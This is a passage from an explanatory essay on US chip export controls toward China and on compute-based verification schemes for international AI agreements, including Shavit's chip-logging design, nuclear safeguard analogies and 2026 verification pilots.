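The rule's manufacturing controls resembled Khan's plan. They set the threshold for processors at 16 nm, one of the two levels Khan preferred, with a presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned fabs and easier treatment for foreign-owned ones.

The government went much further than Khan on chips, restricting AI chips for all of China at once. Khan would have let most civilian buyers have chips, and would have started with AI chips by recording sales. The bureau, explaining its limits on American help to Chinese fabs, wrote that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made it harder to tell what a product was for. If that is true of chip buyers too, Khan's distinction between civilian and military customers would be very hard to enforce. The government may also have wanted a bigger lead. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes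 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, saying in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

The United States acted alone at first, against Khan's advice. Heim told Wiblin and Harris in June 2023 that the Netherlands and Japan had since adopted roughly the same rules for equipment, but insisted that their rules had little to do with the American ones. ASML needed American lasers and software, which gave the United States a way to press the Dutch.

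People from CSET helped bring about the controls. Khan had joined the White House's National Security Council in 2021, and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, also worked at the White House. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* recounts how Matheny and another official, Tarun Chhabra, told the new head of export controls, Alan Estevez, over breakfast in 2022 that they were planning something big. The same article says a group of scholars turned their ideas into policy unusually quickly. This is good evidence that these people influenced the controls, but it does not show that officials worked from the reports. On civilian chips, officials did the opposite of what the reports advised. There is no comparable evidence that Anderljung's notes or Heim's posts had any effect.

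Heim correctly forecast tighter limits, but the forecast about weapons has not come true so far. The bureau put AI chips on its list of civilian goods with military uses, which is separate from the US weapons list.

### Loopholes and later changes

In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Sheehan (2022) expected the rule to deprive China of most of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. It did not do so in the first year, because Nvidia could legally sell China modified chips that were as fast as before but had slower links between them, at about 400 gigabytes per second. Heim estimated that the slower links made training only 10 to 30 per cent less efficient, a loss that a determined developer would accept. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of these modified chips.

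Heim thought the controls would matter more with time. If the best chips double in speed four times while the chips China can buy stay the same, a Chinese developer needs 16 chips to match each American one. If American developers also double their number of chips four times, a Chinese developer needs 256 times as many old chips as the Americans had at the start. But the 2022 rule did not cap the speed of the chips China could buy, because Nvidia could sell it ever faster ones if the connections between chips were slow enough.

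The government closed this gap a year later with new rules that dropped the test of link speed. It announced the rules on 17 October 2023, and they took effect a month later, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). Rhodium Group's *All In* concluded that the rules were also designed to stop buyers from going through other countries and to limit China's use of older lithography machines to make advanced chips.

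The United States later loosened its controls on chips but tightened those on chipmaking equipment. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, three months after blocking it. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that a rule of 29 August 2025 required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain individual licences to send equipment to their own fabs in China.

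Selling chips while restricting chipmaking machines is closer to CSET's original advice than the 2022 rule was, and Heim had also been more confident about controls on machines than about controls on chips. Critics thought this approach gave away too much. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China policy for both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the sales were a "bridge" through China's shortage until it could make its own chips. Khan and Flynn had feared instead that a shortage would drive Chinese buyers to Chinese fabs. Tobin's argument is stronger if China is building its industry as fast as it can regardless of what it imports, and CSIS's account of the years since 2018 suggests that it may be.

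### Chinese chips, smuggling and the gap between models

Khan wrote in 2021 that China's fabs could not get past 7 nm without ASML's best machines, which the Dutch government had kept from China since 2019. At the time SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was making small numbers of 14 nm chips. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC. The controls had not stopped China from reaching that level, but two years later Tobin still judged that it had not become self-reliant in advanced AI chips. This fits CSET's view that machines are the harder part to replace, but it does not show how much the 2022 controls slowed China's progress, since the Dutch refusal came first.

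China has also retaliated in a way Khan anticipated. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium, a metal used in some chips. It added several rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs.

Smuggling has weakened the controls on chips. Tavenner cited an estimate that smugglers took 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that is right, it is about a quarter of the number Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI at the end of 2025, assuming the chips were equally powerful. American prosecutors brought several cases in 2025 against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling on this scale is a failure of enforcement, but it also suggests that the controls cause a shortage, because few buyers would pay a smuggler for chips they could order legally.

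By late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest American ones. Critics of the controls can point out that this gap is small after four years of restrictions, although a small gap in ability can correspond to a large gap in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. If so, a developer who reaches that ability six months after the leader needs only about 40 per cent as much compute as the leader did.

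Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Export controls on chips cannot prevent distillation, because a developer can get an American model's answers over the internet.

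## Compute in proposals for international agreements

Export controls let one state limit another's computing power without its consent. In an arms control agreement, rival states accept limits on themselves, and each needs a way to check whether the others comply. "AI, Verification, and Arms Control", the three-page essay that forms Appendix IV of Brundage and colleagues' 2020 report, discusses such agreements.

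### The four conditions of 2020

No higher authority can punish a state for breaking a treaty, so arms control depends on reciprocity. A state that builds a forbidden weapon can expect its rivals to build it too. This threat is weak if a state thinks it can cheat undetected, and a state may even cheat because it assumes the others already do.

Citing the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and Sean Watts, and their own co-author Paul Scharre, Brundage and colleagues listed four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed:

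1. There is a clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons.
2. The horror of the weapon outweighs its military value.
3. States can check that others comply, through formal inspections or in some other way.
4. Only a few states have to take part.

Arms control has a mixed record. States have banned blinding lasers and exploding bullets with some success. Early rules on submarines, bombing from the air and poison gas broke down in wartime, even though many states had wanted them to hold.

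Brundage and colleagues doubted that AI met the conditions. AI is widely available, so many states would have to take part. The same techniques have civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to define what a ban would cover, and armies have more reason than companies to hide their work. They thought a ban on all military AI would probably fail, but bans on particular uses might work. Their main example was lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human decision and have been a subject of United Nations talks since 2014.

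The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues connects compute with treaties only in the last two paragraphs of an appendix. They suggested that states might verify a future agreement through export controls and on-site inspections, since officials can count, track and inspect chips. They said it was unclear what "hardware-based verification efforts might look like" and described the discussion as exploratory in a footnote. Their one example was a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons. They did not propose an international limit on the compute used to train a model, or a plan for verifying a treaty through chips.

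### How inspectors account for uranium

Later writers took nuclear safeguards as their model. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share to around 3 to 5 per cent for most reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. The same type of centrifuge can produce either, so an inspector who finds centrifuges still has to learn what they are producing.

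The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided states into two groups, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, while the others agreed not to acquire weapons and accepted safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Safeguards begin with a declaration of the state's nuclear material and the places that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with what they find:

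unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520. If inspectors measure only 495, 25 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. They have to return often enough to notice a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon.

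### Chips compared with uranium

In an appendix to their 2024 report, Sastry and colleagues compared AI training with uranium enrichment. Both need an input that is difficult and expensive to produce, and both can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. The first four rows of this table draw on their comparison, and the last two are based on the physics of uranium and the pace of the chip market.

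| Trait | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled dual-use good | Only one company at some steps of production |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation | No radiation, but large data centres are conspicuous |
| Measurability | Quantity and level of enrichment | Number and speed, but not past use |
| Civilian use | Mostly reactor fuel | Many kinds of computing |
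| Shelf life | Hundreds of millions of years | A few years before newer chips far outperform them |
| After use | Spent | Ready for the next job |

Chips have an advantage over uranium in scarcity, but they are harder to find in transit because a radiation detector at a port can reveal uranium but not a crate of processors. Their many uses are also a problem. Highly enriched uranium has few possible purposes, whereas the same data centre might run a climate model, a chatbot or a weapons project.

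The last row matters most for a treaty. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. The data are the material, and the trained model is the product. A count of chips, like a count of centrifuges, therefore measures a state's capacity. Inspectors would find the same number of chips whether or not an owner had run a forbidden project the month before, so an agreement to limit training needs evidence of how owners have used their chips.

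Nuclear inspectors can examine the uranium that comes out of centrifuges, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy or send abroad in secret. Sastry and colleagues see this as a serious limit of the nuclear analogy. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, but someone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training.

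Chips become outdated quickly, which helps inspectors because a secret stockpile falls further behind the newest chips every year. But an old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new, and better algorithms let its owner do more with the same number of operations.

Sastry and colleagues also warn against idealizing the nuclear system. States built it over decades, mostly in response to crises, and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons, partly through illegal networks.

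### What the first treaty papers said about chips

In 2021 and 2022, three papers went further into AI and arms control. They contain surprisingly little about training compute.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, examined how inspectors could tell whether AI controls a particular function of a weapon, such as a drone's decision to fire. States would open only the relevant parts of the drone to inspection. One method was for inspectors to look for AI chips. If the firing system contains none and is not connected to any part that has them, AI probably does not control it.

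Mittelsteadt focused on the chips that run a finished model inside a weapon, and said that training chips mattered less for this purpose. A search for AI chips could still miss some weapons, because an ordinary processor can also run AI, though more slowly, and that might be enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt therefore recommended the search as a "first pass" before closer inspection.

A month later, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempts to control nuclear technology after the Second World War. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe listed differences between AI and nuclear technology, but did not include computing power in the list. They noted that states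 can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments without the other side's help, and thought the nuclear supply chain was easier to control without much disruption to industry.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, came closest to a proposal about compute. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by Scharre and Megan Lamberth, appeared five days after the American chip controls of October 2022. It explains that inspecting software is a weak safeguard because a state could show inspectors a harmless program and install a forbidden one as soon as they left, far faster than it could build more missiles.

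Restricting compute was one of three alternatives to inspection that Scharre and Lamberth considered. States might control specialised AI chips, provided that the forbidden ability needed them, or limit large-scale computing, provided that others could observe or track it. Both options depended on chip production staying concentrated among a few producers. Scharre and Lamberth recommended export controls at the chokepoints, but warned that these could also push other states to build their own factories. Their discussion of compute takes up three paragraphs of a long paper and does not explain how an inspector would establish what a chip had been used for.

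### Shavit's design

In March 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first full technical design for one state to check another's training runs. The title refers to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The design has three parts and assumes a chip owner who would like to break the rules but will do so only if the inspectors are unlikely to notice.

During training, developers divide a large model's weights among many chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the work and copy the weights in its memory. The owner would keep the copy. The firmware would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and store it where the owner could not alter it. The inspector would see only the hash, which does not reveal the weights. The timing would have to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in harmless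 weights just before each copy.

**Proof of training.** The owner also keeps a transcript of every run, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and complete copies of the model saved at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash, the owner has to produce the transcript that led to it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector picks a few short stretches. For each one, a computer starts from a saved copy, repeats the training steps, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The check runs on machines that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so the owner's data stay secret.

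Inspectors need to know which chips exist and who owns them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. An international body would register each chip at the factory and track it to its owner. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the chips or have them brought to a neutral site. They would check the serial numbers, read the logs and look for tampering.

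Remote attestation could in principle replace inspectors' visits. Shavit did not think it would withstand tampering by a government with unlimited physical access to its own chips, but expected most such tampering to leave damage that an inspector could see.

A state could use the system to enforce several kinds of rule. A transcript shows the total compute and whether the data included, for example, computer exploits, and it lets inspectors test the finished model. This would let a state forbid particular projects without limiting AI in general.

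### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need only one incriminating log to catch a forbidden run, so they do not have to find every chip that took part in it. Shavit calculated how many chips they would need to examine. In one of his cases, an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end.

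If the chips work at their full speed of 10^15 operations per second, 314 of them can complete the run in a year. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is therefore 314 in 100,000, or 0.314 per cent. Each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average. The chance that it saves them at least once in 30 days is:

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 95 per cent

A single inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of 0.314 × 0.95, or about 0.3 per cent. That sounds hopeless, but the chances add up. The probability that every inspection misses is:

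(1 − 0.00298)^(number of inspections)

The owner's chance of escaping detection falls to 10 per cent after 771 inspections. Inspectors would have to examine about 63 chips a month, or fewer than 1 per cent of the stock over the year. Shavit estimated that using fewer chips for longer would improve the owner's chance of escape by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors would have more opportunities to find each chip.

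The size of the training run matters much more. To catch a run as small as GPT-3's, inspectors would need to examine 24,300 of the 100,000 chips every year, but for a run of about 10^26 operations they would need to examine only 60. Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 operations, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 inspectors if each could examine 1,000, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

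Sampling also works in cases where subtraction does not. Under Shavit's formula, about 1,300 inspections a year would give the same 90 per cent probability of catching a run of 10^26 operations at a company with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A log from the early part of a run does not prove that the run exceeded the limit, since the owner could have stopped before reaching it. The calculation therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit. To enforce a limit of exactly 10^25, inspectors would have to look for runs half that size.

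### What the design leaves unsolved

The calculation holds only if finding a log is enough to expose the owner. That requires a secure proof of training, which nobody knew how to make. Other researchers had already fooled an earlier version, and a government could afford to spend more on faking a transcript than on the original training run.

Shavit suggested that owners register their data and settings before training starts. This would stop them from inventing a transcript to fit a log, because they would not know in advance when the chip would save the model's weights. But he did not see how to apply this to reinforcement learning, where the data may not exist until the model produces them. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2023, so this gap has become more serious.

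Chips are also used for other work, such as climate simulations, that the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training runs. Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found a way to do this. The system could then show only that no forbidden run had taken place on the chips the owner allowed inspectors to monitor. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 posed a similar problem, because many lacked the necessary security features.

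Another problem is that the chip maker supplies the firmware. China already suspects Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips, and would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's assurance that the logs were accurate. Shavit recommended open designs for the security parts of the chip, so that each state could examine them.

### Secret sites and cheaper training

A state could sign an agreement, open its declared data centres to inspectors and train a forbidden model somewhere else. The nuclear record gives some reason to worry. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, found that IAEA safeguards, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. However, in each case the state abandoned its weapons programme, or others discovered it, before the state had a bomb.

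Shavit proposes a register of chips to make secret sites harder to supply. If inspectors know about every new chip from the day it leaves the factory, a secret site has to run on chips that somebody has reported lost or that predate the register. Other states could find secret chip factories by tracking sales of lithography machines.

This is convincing for chips made after an agreement, but a great many would already be in circulation. Tavenner's figure for chips smuggled into China is 450,000. If one owner had a tenth of that number, each as fast as an H100, and ran them at 30 per cent of their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for such chips, and intelligence services to look for the rest.

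Perfect detection may not be necessary. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought verification was good enough if it revealed any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond. A hidden site that falls steadily behind the frontier might not be militarily significant, but it would be if the danger came from a fixed level of AI ability that old chips could reach.

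Better algorithms make that second case harder. If the compute needed for an ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the 771 inspections in Shavit's example become about 4,600 a year later and 28,000 the year after that. Shavit conceded that the number would grow, but argued that the training runs of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, which remain large and easy to detect. An agreement to slow the leading developers could therefore last longer than an agreement to prevent anyone from building AI with a particular ability.

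### Whether rival states would agree

Compute helps with three of the four conditions described in 2020. A limit in FLOP is clearer than a ban on "AI", inspectors can count chips, and few countries can make the best ones. Compute does not help with the fourth, military value, which CNAS considers the most important influence on whether states want arms control. History supports that view. According to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, great powers have never clearly agreed to hold back a potent weapons technology that had no ready substitute.

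AI may be even harder to control internationally than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observed that a state with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, but saw no obvious point at which better AI would stop being an advantage. They also found that radical plans for international control can win wide support when people fear for their existence, though in the 1940s that support was fragile and some of it was cynical.

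Shavit thought states would accept inspections if they got something in return. Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles because it could then be sure the United States was keeping to the same limits. China might similarly agree to inspections of its data centres in exchange for chips that the United States would otherwise refuse to sell. That offer is probably less attractive now that the American government has approved sales of H200 chips to some Chinese customers.

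Even states willing to make an agreement have secrets to protect, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the problems of verification in AI make one another worse. Each added assurance may expose something of strategic value, while limiting the exposure leaves doubts that opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. The article describes a weaker bargain based on warning as somewhat promising, since it would let both sides continue development and reduce the risk of surprise.

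Engineers have partly solved the problem of secrecy in nuclear inspections with "information barriers", devices that examine a warhead and reveal only whether it complies with the agreement. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a computer might similarly send a regulator a single bit of information showing whether its work was within the rules. This protects the owner's secrets, but both sides have to trust the device, so the dispute becomes one over who builds it and who may take it apart.

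### Research and diplomacy in 2026

The idea has reached official bodies since Shavit's paper. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

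Amodo, an engineering firm, builds such tools and so has an interest in their success. It says its field began with a paper published a month before GPT-3, which must be the 2020 report. Amodo is now preparing a trial on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Taps on the network cables will record the traffic between machines, and a separate computer will repeat some of the work to check that the results match. This requires less trust in the chip maker than Shavit's logs did, because some of the evidence comes from equipment outside the chip.

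The start-up Lucid Computing runs another test on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. This should produce better evidence than a developer's own demonstration. Both projects are still very small compared with the data centres a treaty would cover.

Amodo lists three claims that such tools might prove: that certain machines only run finished models rather than train new ones, that a company is using a model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The firm says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

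The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk but have not publicly made that choice. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

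Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if the promise were written down, inspectors could not verify it by counting chips or reading training logs, since neither would show whether an officer had approved a strike. They would need something closer to the drone inspections Mittelsteadt described.
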